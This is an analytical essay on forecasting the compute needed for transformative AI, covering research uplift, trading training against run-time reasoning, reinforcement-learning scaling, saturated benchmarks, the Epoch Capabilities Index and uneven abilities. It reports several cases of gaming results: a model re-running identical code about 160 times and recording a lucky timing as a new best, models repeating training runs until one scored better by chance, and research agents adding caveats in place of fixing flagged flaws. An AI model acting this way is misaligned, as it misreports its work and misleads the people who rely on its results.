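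Mythos Preview shows that a model can greatly speed up work without being able to work independently. Staff reported a fourfold uplift, but only one of 18 people Anthropic surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. When one employee asked it to make some code run faster, it finished the real work and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code until it got a lucky measurement, which it recorded as a new best. An engineer who catches this behavior can still work much faster with the model's help, but the company still needs the engineer. If models become faster and more skilled without becoming more trustworthy, uplift could stall well before 20x.

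### From coding to other cognitive work

The next stage in the AI Futures Model is research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The group estimated its rate of improvement from how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures. The group also cites unpublished preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. In the uplift version with Kokotajlo's inputs, the median date for AI that matches the best human researcher is 13 months after the Automated Coder. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, those 13 months add about one order of magnitude, or more if automated coding speeds up progress.

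Much less evidence supports the step from AI research to everything else, and the group calls this part of its model "very rough". Trends in coding may be a poor guide to other work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) notes that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, despite the rapid surges METR had found. In MIT's own study, workers judged AI on text-based tasks from their jobs, and its performance improved gradually across a wide range of them. This suggests more compute helps outside coding too, but it doesn't show how much compute the hardest tasks need.

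The missing part could be taken from Davidson's curve. On that curve, going from automating half of AI research to automating all of it takes 2.3 orders of magnitude more compute, which raises Kokotajlo's 2e31 to about 4e33. Allowing for the rest of the economy being harder to automate gives roughly 5e34, a twentieth of Davidson's original threshold. But nobody has observed the part of the curve borrowed here, and it accounts for more of the gap between today's models and the final figure than the uplift trend does.

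## Does reasoning at run time change what a training requirement means?

The forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all treat a model's ability as a result of the effective compute used to train it. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, ability has also depended heavily on how much compute a model uses at run time. A training requirement of 1e35 FLOP is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much compute the trained model may use on each task.

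### Training and running a reasoning model

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary pretrained language model. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), developers commonly fine-tune it on long worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass tests. Much valuable work can't be checked this way. Studies the paper cites found that training on mathematics carries over to other subjects, but unevenly.

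The finished model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. It can do this at length and still use far less compute than its training did. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* gives a rule of thumb that a single pass through a model takes roughly the square root of its training compute, so a model trained with 1e26 FLOP uses about 1e13 FLOP per token. Even a billion tokens of reasoning on one problem would take only about a ten-thousandth of its training compute.

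Another way to use inference compute is to run the model many times on the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. This is useful only if someone can easily pick out the successful attempt, and it doesn't help when the chance of success is practically zero, as with the third of tasks near GPT-5's time horizon that the model failed every time. Agents use even more inference compute because they also process what their tools return, such as search results or error messages. In a team of agents, many copies of a model do this at once on different parts of a project.

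More inference can't fully replace training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models' benchmark scores by training compute and by number of tokens used. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. The gains from extra tokens also levelled off in every half-year period, although newer models could usually use more tokens before reaching that point.

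### A curve instead of a threshold

So there are many pairs of training and inference compute that reach the same ability, and together they form a curve. It is roughly L-shaped. At one end, the model has had so little training that no amount of thinking is enough. At the other, it already needs so little inference that further training hardly reduces it. Between the ends, the trade-off is approximately:

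I / I₀ = (T₀ / T)^r

T₀ and I₀ are the starting values of training compute and inference compute per task, and r is the exchange rate. If r is 1.5, a developer who cuts training compute by one order of magnitude has to raise inference compute by 1.5 orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI estimated exchange rates in 2023, mostly from older techniques such as search in board games and generating many candidate programs:

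| Type of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1 OOM | 1 to 2 OOMs |
| Reasoning in steps, or tasks that split into easier parts | 2 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Answers that are cheap to check, with many attempts in parallel | 3 to 4 OOMs | 5 to 6 OOMs |

Reasoning models seem to fit the same pattern. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with about 1e25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, and models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the second figure is about 14 times the first, which is only about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The increase in inference compute is probably smaller still, because a model with less training compute is usually smaller and uses fewer FLOP per token. However, some of the small models may score well because of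 newer methods or training on a larger model's output, which would make inference look like a better substitute for training compute than it is.

This worked example uses Cotra's median of about 1e35 FLOP and her assumption that a transformative model runs at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, so an hour of work takes 3.6e19 FLOP. The table uses an r of 1.5, counts a working year as 2,000 hours, and assumes 2020 algorithms throughout.

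| Training FLOP | Inference FLOP per hour of work | Training plus a year's work of 10,000 researchers | Training plus a year's work of 2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e35 | 3.6e19 | 1e35 | 1e35 |
| 1e34 | 1.1e21 | 1e34 | 1.5e34 |
| 1e33 | 3.6e22 | 1e33 | 1.5e35 |

A company that only wants to automate its own research should train less and let the model reason longer, because inference is a negligible part of its total in every row. For automating work across the economy, the middle row has the lowest total, and cutting training compute to 1e33 raises the total above its original level. The best balance between training and inference therefore depends on how much work the AI has to do, which a training requirement doesn't account for.

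The curve probably can't extend much below 1e33. Epoch AI expected combinations of techniques to save at most two to three orders of magnitude of training compute on ordinary tasks, and nobody has measured how much training compute can be replaced by run-time compute for models anywhere near this size.

Extra reasoning at run time may also replace less training compute on hard tasks. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and the larger one took nine times the training compute. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that on SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much per extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. Two models are a small sample, but if this pattern is general, longer reasoning is a poor substitute for more training compute when the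 tasks are those that transformative AI would have to do.

### Did the gains since 2024 come from longer thinking?

If recent models are better mainly because they think for longer, their scores are weaker evidence of what training compute can achieve. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the first reasoning models did improve mainly by thinking for longer. He compared a base model with the reasoning model made from it. Reinforcement learning gave a notable improvement with the length of the reasoning held fixed, but a much larger improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, which the training had made useful. In a later essay, Ord acknowledges the main evidence against this view, which is that reasoning models beat their base models on mathematics and science even with thinking turned off.

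Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, suggested in January 2026 that over half of the previous year's gains might have come from inference. He partly withdrew this in July. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he explains that he changed his mind because of an analysis by Redwood Research, which compared what AI and people cost to complete METR's tasks. For tasks near the limit of each model's ability, AI's cost stayed at around 3% of the human cost as the tasks got longer. Models were writing hundreds or thousands of times more reasoning than a few years earlier, but mostly because people were giving them bigger jobs.

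That is good evidence that AI hasn't become less affordable. It's weaker evidence about where the ability came from, because a model could need very long chains of thought for a long task and still be cheap compared with a person. Costs also look different on other tests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required costlier models, even though the price of any fixed level of performance was falling fast.

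Estimates differ widely on how much extra inference would have matched the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The AI Futures Model counts this improvement as four orders of magnitude of effective compute. By Ord's exchange rates between training and inference, a developer could have matched it with six orders of magnitude more inference if the gain was equivalent to extra pretraining, or with two if it was equivalent to extra reinforcement learning. One of the model's creators replied that on long tasks no practical amount of inference would have been enough. In METR's tests, GPT-4o levelled off at a time horizon of around ten minutes however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 got past two hours. On ten-minute tasks the two models cost roughly the same to run, so almost any exchange rate can be right at some level of task difficulty.

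This reply seems correct for the tasks that matter to forecasters, but it implies a surprisingly high rate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and so, by Epoch AI's estimate, at most three times as much as GPT-4. Training efficiency must then account for a factor of more than 3,000 in under two and a half years, or nearly 30-fold a year. If longer thinking instead contributed two of the four orders of magnitude, training efficiency grew only about fourfold a year.

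Training and inference multiply each other's effects, so no single percentage can settle the dispute over how much each contributes. GPT-4o gained little from a larger token budget, and o3 would lose much of its advantage without its long reasoning.

Pretraining contributed little to o3's advantage, as Kaplan's loss figures showed, but it has mattered more since then. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined how well models reason without writing out steps. Models with lower perplexity, meaning that they predicted text better after pretraining, did better at this, and some architecture changes also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by draganover, collects more evidence of the link with perplexity. Better pretraining therefore lets a model do more reasoning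 with each token, which extra thinking time alone can't do.

But counting tokens can miss some of the inference compute. According to a news report that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. If so, some of its extra computation happens within each token. Looping would also raise its training compute above the usual six FLOP per parameter per token.

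### Can reinforcement learning keep scaling?

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Ord used them to compare the gains from reinforcement learning and inference. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is consistent with this: the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold.

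Ord then combined this result with estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute, about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4, improves performance as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Getting the same gain from reinforcement learning would take about a millionfold increase in the compute used for it. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn little more from a long attempt at a problem than whether it succeeded, whereas in pretraining it can learn something from every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

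Developers could accept such poor returns while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. Grok 4's training compute was split roughly evenly between reinforcement learning and pretraining. From there, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply total training compute by 5.5, and a millionfold increase would take reinforcement learning from about 2.5e26 to 2.5e32 FLOP. In October 2025, Ord thought one more tenfold increase might end developers' ability to scale reinforcement learning at little added expense.

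Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these estimates rest on very little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and there were few points to estimate a slope from. Better algorithms could also make the slope steeper. In one published comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, a standard method. Doubling the slope halves the orders of magnitude of additional compute needed, so Ord's millionfold increase would become a thousandfold one. Even that would take Grok 4's reinforcement learning to 2.5e29 FLOP, about 500 times the compute of its entire training run.

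Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of reasoning at run time. For those tasks, run-time compute can't be traded for training compute, so a comparison based on AIME undervalues the training.

A year after Ord's essay, time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. But developers had also gone back to scaling pretraining, so this doesn't show that he was wrong about reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to "big bets" on both, and Wiblin attributes Claude Mythos's jump in ability to a new pretraining run. The companies haven't published how much reinforcement learning their 2026 models received, so outsiders can't extend Ord's curve to them. His figures still make it unlikely that reinforcement learning alone could provide several more orders of magnitude of effective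 compute.

### What happens to the old distributions?

Whether reasoning lowers the training requirement depends on how a forecaster converts recent models into effective compute. The yearly tripling of efficiency doesn't cover reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla cites figures showing that reasoning was worth about ten times the training compute on GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks. A forecaster who assumes the yearly tripling could therefore account for reasoning by putting the 2026 frontier at 4e30 eFLOP instead of 4e29, or by lowering the requirement by a factor of ten, but doing both would count the gain twice.

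A faster rate of progress may already include this gain. The AI Futures Model's figure for GPT-5 does, because it reflects everything the finished model can do. Counted this way, reasoning is an algorithmic improvement like any other, and the training requirement with 2020 algorithms does not change. Before o1, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that techniques such as tool use and choosing the best of several answers typically improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. These techniques added less than 10% to the cost of training, though some made the model up to about 100 times as expensive to run.

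Developers could still lower the training requirement further by letting models think for longer. Wiblin notes that if AI costs 3% as much as a person, an employer could give it about 30 times as much inference before losing money. With an r of 1.5, that would have about the same effect as ten times the training compute. Lowering the requirement by one order of magnitude therefore seems reasonable for most work, and three or four may be possible where a program can check the answers. No published exchange rate covers work in which a model has to learn an unfamiliar skill over weeks, so these rates are not a reason to lower the long-horizon anchor in particular.

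In Davidson's 2023 model, enormous amounts of inference compute could already substitute for training compute and bring full automation sooner, which is one reason his median date was earlier than Cotra's. A forecaster who lowers Davidson's training requirement because of reasoning models and then runs his simulation would count part of the effect twice.

Some inference compute also goes toward training. A developer can let a model think at length about many problems, train a new model of similar size on the best results, and repeat the process, much as DeepMind did with the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this are in place, though outsiders can't see whether companies are doing it. If it works, the new model can quickly do tasks that took the old one much longer. The compute used to generate the results then belongs in the training total, and leaving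 it out understates the requirement.

The total compute needed for transformative AI can rise even when the training requirement falls. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if the first human-level systems have to think for a long time, developers will be able to run fewer copies of them. This matters because Cotra defined a transformative model by the effect of many copies. A model that needed 10,000 chips running constantly to do one scientist's work would meet a training requirement without changing the world much.

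That situation might not last long. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, which would offset a thousandfold increase in running costs in three to four years. Ruiloba Portilla's median is 73-fold a year, but his estimates vary enormously, and small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. The supply of computation is also growing. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that global capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of the world's AI chips had grown 2.6-fold.

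## What can a nearly solved benchmark still say about the requirement?

Longer reasoning and better training have pushed scores on many benchmarks close to their maximum. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic fields. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Another is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes.

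The rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam slightly overstates how much models improved. The exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer, so the first scores were bound to be low, and those models were tested without tools.

### Why a high score reveals so little

A benchmark score usually follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log10(C / C50)))

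C is the model's effective compute, C50 is the amount at which it would score 50%, and s sets how steeply the score rises. If s is 2, a model that starts at 50% gains 38 percentage points from the first tenfold increase in effective compute, 10 from the second and less than 2 from the third.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models have reached the flat top of this curve. Two models that score 98% and 99% could differ greatly in ability, or a few errors in the answer key could explain the whole gap in their scores. A saturated score therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

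*A benchmark is a sensor* uses FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as an example. A score of 50% locates a model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% locates it only to within 4 points. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so a 4-point margin equals more than three months of progress in either direction.

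### What a forecaster in 2023 might have concluded

People who score well on hard exams tend to be able to do professional work, so a forecaster in 2023 who saw the 2026 scores in advance could reasonably have expected large economic effects at the same time. She might have placed such models at the point on Davidson's curve where AI can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. If the 2026 frontier is at 4e29 eFLOP in 2020 terms, this placement puts the full-automation threshold at 4e33 eFLOP.

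Revenue suggests that AI does only about 1% of the world's cognitive work, which gives a threshold of 4e35 on Crox's version of the curve. Exam results give a threshold 100 times lower. This lower threshold is unjustified if the exams were easier than the work they were meant to represent, or if developers trained their models specifically for them. But it could be right if the models can do the work and businesses have been slow to use them.

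### Passing the tests without finishing the job

The most direct evidence that tests are easier than work comes from software. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real bugs from twelve popular Python projects, and automated tests check whether each fix works. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

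The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human fixes that the projects had accepted years before. Some AI fixes were badly written, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

This gap looks modest when converted into compute. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, passed the tests on 63 of 95 bugs, or about two thirds. If maintainers would accept half of those fixes, its score by their standard is about one third. On the curve above, with s at 2, rising from one third to two thirds takes about 0.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute. That is less than a year of progress if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

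The true gap could be smaller, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. But the human-written fixes changed only about 17 lines of code on average, and larger tasks give a model more chances to do something a maintainer wouldn't accept. METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than the test scores, which would mean the gap grows as models improve.

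Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests in open-source projects often check for one particular change, so they can fail a different solution that works. This seems to be rare in SWE-bench Verified. When METR's maintainers reviewed AI fixes that had failed the tests, they found valid fixes for only one of 27 bugs.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work instead of a standard benchmark. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

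### Training towards the test

Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and they can train on similar problems. Epoch AI warns that this may lead its index to overestimate some models, and sees signs that makers of open-weight models train this way more aggressively. The risk of overestimation is especially high for SWE-bench Verified because its bugs and their solutions have been public for years, so a model may have seen them in training.

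If developers concentrate on certain tests, their models should score higher on those tests than their general ability would predict. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fell short on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The paper treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code. The Claude results could reflect practice on the benchmark or a real specialisation in programming, which would be useful to customers.

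Even on a new benchmark like ARC-AGI-3, the rapid rise in scores could reflect either general progress or practice on similar games. Comparing scores on a public benchmark with scores on unseen questions of the same kind would reveal memorised answers, but not heavy practice on that kind of question.

Practice changes what a score implies about the compute requirement. If a developer can reach 95% by training a model on a million similar generated puzzles, the score reflects how easy such puzzles are to generate and check, as well as the model's effective compute. This method would help much less with work that a program can't grade.

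### Slow adoption

Davidson expected businesses to take years to make full use of what AI can do, so some delay is expected. The jump in Anthropic's revenue between May and July 2026 might come from customers catching up with abilities the models already had, but new abilities could explain part of it, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in late July. Growing use of an unchanged model would be clearer evidence of a delay.

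Slow adoption can't account for Hong's result, because Epoch AI gave the models the tasks directly and still found their work inadequate. It also doesn't explain why experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in METR's early 2025 experiment. They were already using the tools, and the best models of the time could fix 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified without help. Slow adoption is probably part of the reason that economic effects lag behind test scores, but there is stronger evidence that the tests are easier than real work.

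### Linking easy and hard tests

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single one can track progress for long. The ECI gets around this by combining many of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the approach, which comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

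score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Scores from models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark show how far apart the two are in difficulty, and a chain of such overlaps connects the benchmarks used for GPT-4 to those used in 2026. The original paper fitted all three quantities at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

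A benchmark's slope determines how quickly it saturates. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. If ARC-AGI-2 is as steep as ARC-AGI, the rise from 3% to 95.8% takes about 31 points. The best models gained roughly 27 points on the index between o3 and the models of November 2026, so fairly steady progress is enough to explain the apparent leap.

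Epoch AI calculated these values in September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121 to 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 to 144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 151 to 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159 to 166 |

The two fixed values set the scale. In November, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which jointly estimates a range of plausible values for every AI model and benchmark. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) lists better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change.

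Saturation still causes trouble in the new version, which can't handle a score of exactly 100%. Epoch AI replaces such scores with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. It could do so because, under the formula, an expected score of 99.9% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope corresponds to a capability 11 points higher than an expected score of 99%. A model's other scores limit the effect, but the best models have the most scores near 100%.

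Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 a few days after the change. That is six points above the 168 projected for that week by the trend Epoch AI fitted in September. Six points is about five months of progress, though some of the difference may come from the new method.

### From index points to compute

Converting the index into effective compute requires models that differ in compute but not in algorithms. Models within each of Meta's Llama families come close to this. Llama 3.1 405B used about 50 times the compute of the 8B version, or 1.7 orders of magnitude more, and scored 13.6 points higher, which is 8 points per order of magnitude. Ho and colleagues found an average across three Llama families that works out to about 9, with a range from roughly 7 to 11.

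The AI Futures Project's assumptions imply 15 points per order of magnitude if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Llama 3.1 405B scored 129 after 3.8e25 FLOP of training, and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.5 points higher. At 15 points per order of magnitude, that gap implies 6.5e27 eFLOP for Claude Fable 5 in 2024 terms, and at 9.2 points it implies 1.7e29. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2024, those figures become about 5e29 and 1.3e31 in 2020 terms.

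This roughly matches the upper part of the earlier range for the 2026 frontier, 3e28 to 1e31 eFLOP. The agreement is useful because the Llama rate doesn't rely on a guess about algorithmic progress since 2024. But those Llama models didn't reason at length before answering. Some of Fable 5's lead comes from reasoning and from training on problems like those in the benchmarks, and the conversion counts the whole lead as effective compute.

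### No mark for transformative AI

The index has no maximum, and Epoch AI says that its absolute values mean nothing by themselves. A benchmark can be placed on the scale only by using the scores of models tested on it. If every model scores close to zero, the data show that the benchmark is hard but give little information about how hard. Transformative AI isn't a benchmark, so there are no model scores with which to place it on the scale.

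Someone could simply choose an index value for transformative AI. Suppose it is 200, which is 26 points above Claude Fable 5.2. With a current frontier of 4e29 eFLOP and 15 points per order of magnitude, the requirement is about 2e31 FLOP in 2020 terms. With an index of 250 and 9.2 points per order of magnitude, it is about 7e37. The range between these two guesses includes the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors and ends just below the median of her long-horizon anchor.

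Translating the index into time horizons doesn't help much. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point increase roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, but a forecaster would still have to decide what time horizon transformative AI needs.

### Which inferences hold up

A high score still sets an upper limit on the compute needed for the ability the test measures. GPT-6.2 Astra can infer unfamiliar rules from a few small examples, so an estimate that this would take 1e35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms was probably too high by several orders of magnitude. The limit doesn't apply to other abilities, such as managing a project for a year, unless we have separate reason to think they take no more compute.

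Comparisons between models are also valid, as long as neither model scores too close to the maximum. The best ECI scores rose about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and 14 among reasoning models. But faster growth on the index isn't by itself evidence that the requirement is lower, because better algorithms may have made effective compute grow faster too.

Partial scores on real jobs would be far more informative about how much human work AI can do than near-perfect scores on exams, because a percentage on an exam can't be read as a percentage of human work. If several generations of models took the same set of tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, researchers could use the scores to place the difficulty of that work on the ECI scale. They could then express the gap between the best model and an acceptable employee in orders of magnitude of effective compute, at least for one kind of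 research job.

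## How do uneven abilities affect the estimate?

A capability index puts all of a model's abilities on one scale. This is a fair simplification if models improve at all kinds of tasks together, but by late 2026 that was only partly true. Models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet they miscounted objects in pictures. If transformative AI has to do everything, the compute requirement depends on the tasks models are worst at, however good they are on average.

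### Proving theorems and doing research

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, almost certainly no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. So models can produce original ideas, at least when a program can check the result.

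Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the models did much worse at inventing a training method. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to find a better way to train a model after pretraining. It compared their results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training but still couldn't match its results, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle.

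In a broader test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers, gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

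The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small datasets, some made by hand, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

Both studies set a high standard. Epoch AI compared against a method that had worked well enough to publish, without counting the ideas that researchers had tried and abandoned. In the other study, the authors had spent months on their questions and knew that an AI had written the papers they were grading. Many human researchers would also fail to produce a publishable paper in six days. But a shortage of resources doesn't explain the result, because the agents stopped with time left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

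### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Some weaknesses are much more basic. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The questions come in sets of four similar ones, and the researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a set right four times each. The top five averaged 86% on this measure. Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

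The exam exaggerates the weakness because its makers kept a question only if at least one model in a mid-2026 panel had got it wrong in at least one of four tries. They also required at least three of four people to have solved the first question in each set. Even so, people working without tools got only 91% of those first questions right, a lower score than the best models got on the whole exam.

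However, people and models make different mistakes. On the questions Kelly and colleagues considered, people did worst on mathematics and logic and best on pictures, while the reverse was true for models. Since employers have designed jobs around what people find easy, a model can do better than a person on average and still get stuck on a step nobody thought was difficult.

Asking a model the same question again doesn't always help. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and its chance of being right at least once in four tries was only 97.9%, so it was getting almost the same few questions wrong every time. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake on a set of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one of them, so it didn't lack a general ability such as counting objects. A model can therefore count well enough for one picture but not for a nearly identical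 one, which makes it hard to say how much compute "counting objects" needs.

The answer also depends on how many errors an employer will accept. Going from 98% success to 99.9% takes 1.5 more orders of magnitude of effective compute on the S-shaped curve used earlier for benchmark scores, with the same illustrative slope. A job could therefore be automated much earlier if someone checks the work.

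### One threshold per task

Suppose that these complications don't matter and that AI can do task i once its effective compute reaches a definite threshold, T_i. Then:

Requirement for full automation = max(T_1, T_2, …, T_n)

An average score gives little information about this maximum. The table shows two imaginary economies, each with five equally valuable tasks and an average threshold of 1e30 eFLOP (averaging the exponents).

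| | Thresholds of the five tasks (eFLOP) | Tasks AI can do at 4e29 | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar tasks | 1e28, 1e29, 1e30, 1e31, 1e32 | 2 of 5 | 1e32 |
| Uneven tasks | 1e27, 1e28, 1e29, 1e30, 1e36 | 3 of 5 | 1e36 |

At 4e29 eFLOP, the middle estimate for the 2026 frontier, AI has automated more of the uneven economy than of the other, yet full automation of the uneven economy needs 10,000 times as much compute. Between 1e28 and 1e30 eFLOP, AI gains one task per order of magnitude in both economies, so the trend doesn't show which economy is which. A forecaster who extended that trend in the uneven economy would predict full automation at 1e31 eFLOP, which is five orders of magnitude too low.

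Scores on real work have the same limitation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average on 11 of Epoch AI's own tasks. Closing the remaining 35% gap could require anywhere from one to six orders of magnitude more compute.

The definition of full automation matters more as the number of tasks grows. If the tasks' compute thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the hardest of 100 tasks is typically about five orders of magnitude above the average, and the hardest of 10,000 is nearly eight above it. Dividing the same jobs into smaller tasks would therefore raise the compute needed to automate all of them. The threshold for automating 99% of tasks stays about 4.7 orders of magnitude above the average, however many tasks there are. This is a good reason to forecast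 when AI can do "practically all" tasks, as Davidson does, instead of literally all of them.

### What unevenness does to Davidson's gap

Davidson's effective FLOP gap, the increase in effective compute needed to go from 20% to full automation, measures how uneven AI abilities are. In the table, the gap is four orders of magnitude for the similar tasks, which matches his best guess, and nine for the uneven tasks, which is slightly above the top of his range.

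Suppose models could do a fifth of all cognitive work at 4e29 eFLOP. Davidson expected this to take 1e32 eFLOP, which is 2.4 orders of magnitude more. Crox's method keeps the gap between this threshold and full automation at four orders of magnitude, so the full-automation threshold also falls by 2.4, from 1e36 to 4e33 eFLOP. This is correct if every task turned out to need less compute than the comparison with brains suggested.

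But the easiest fifth of tasks may have come early because they suit current training methods. In that case, the hardest tasks still need 1e36, and the gap between them and the easiest fifth has widened to 6.4 orders of magnitude. If the requirement for the hardest tasks fell by half as many orders of magnitude as it did for the easiest fifth, their threshold is 6e34. Strong results on some tasks should therefore lower the 20% point more than the 100% point, unless there is evidence that the hard tasks have become easier too.

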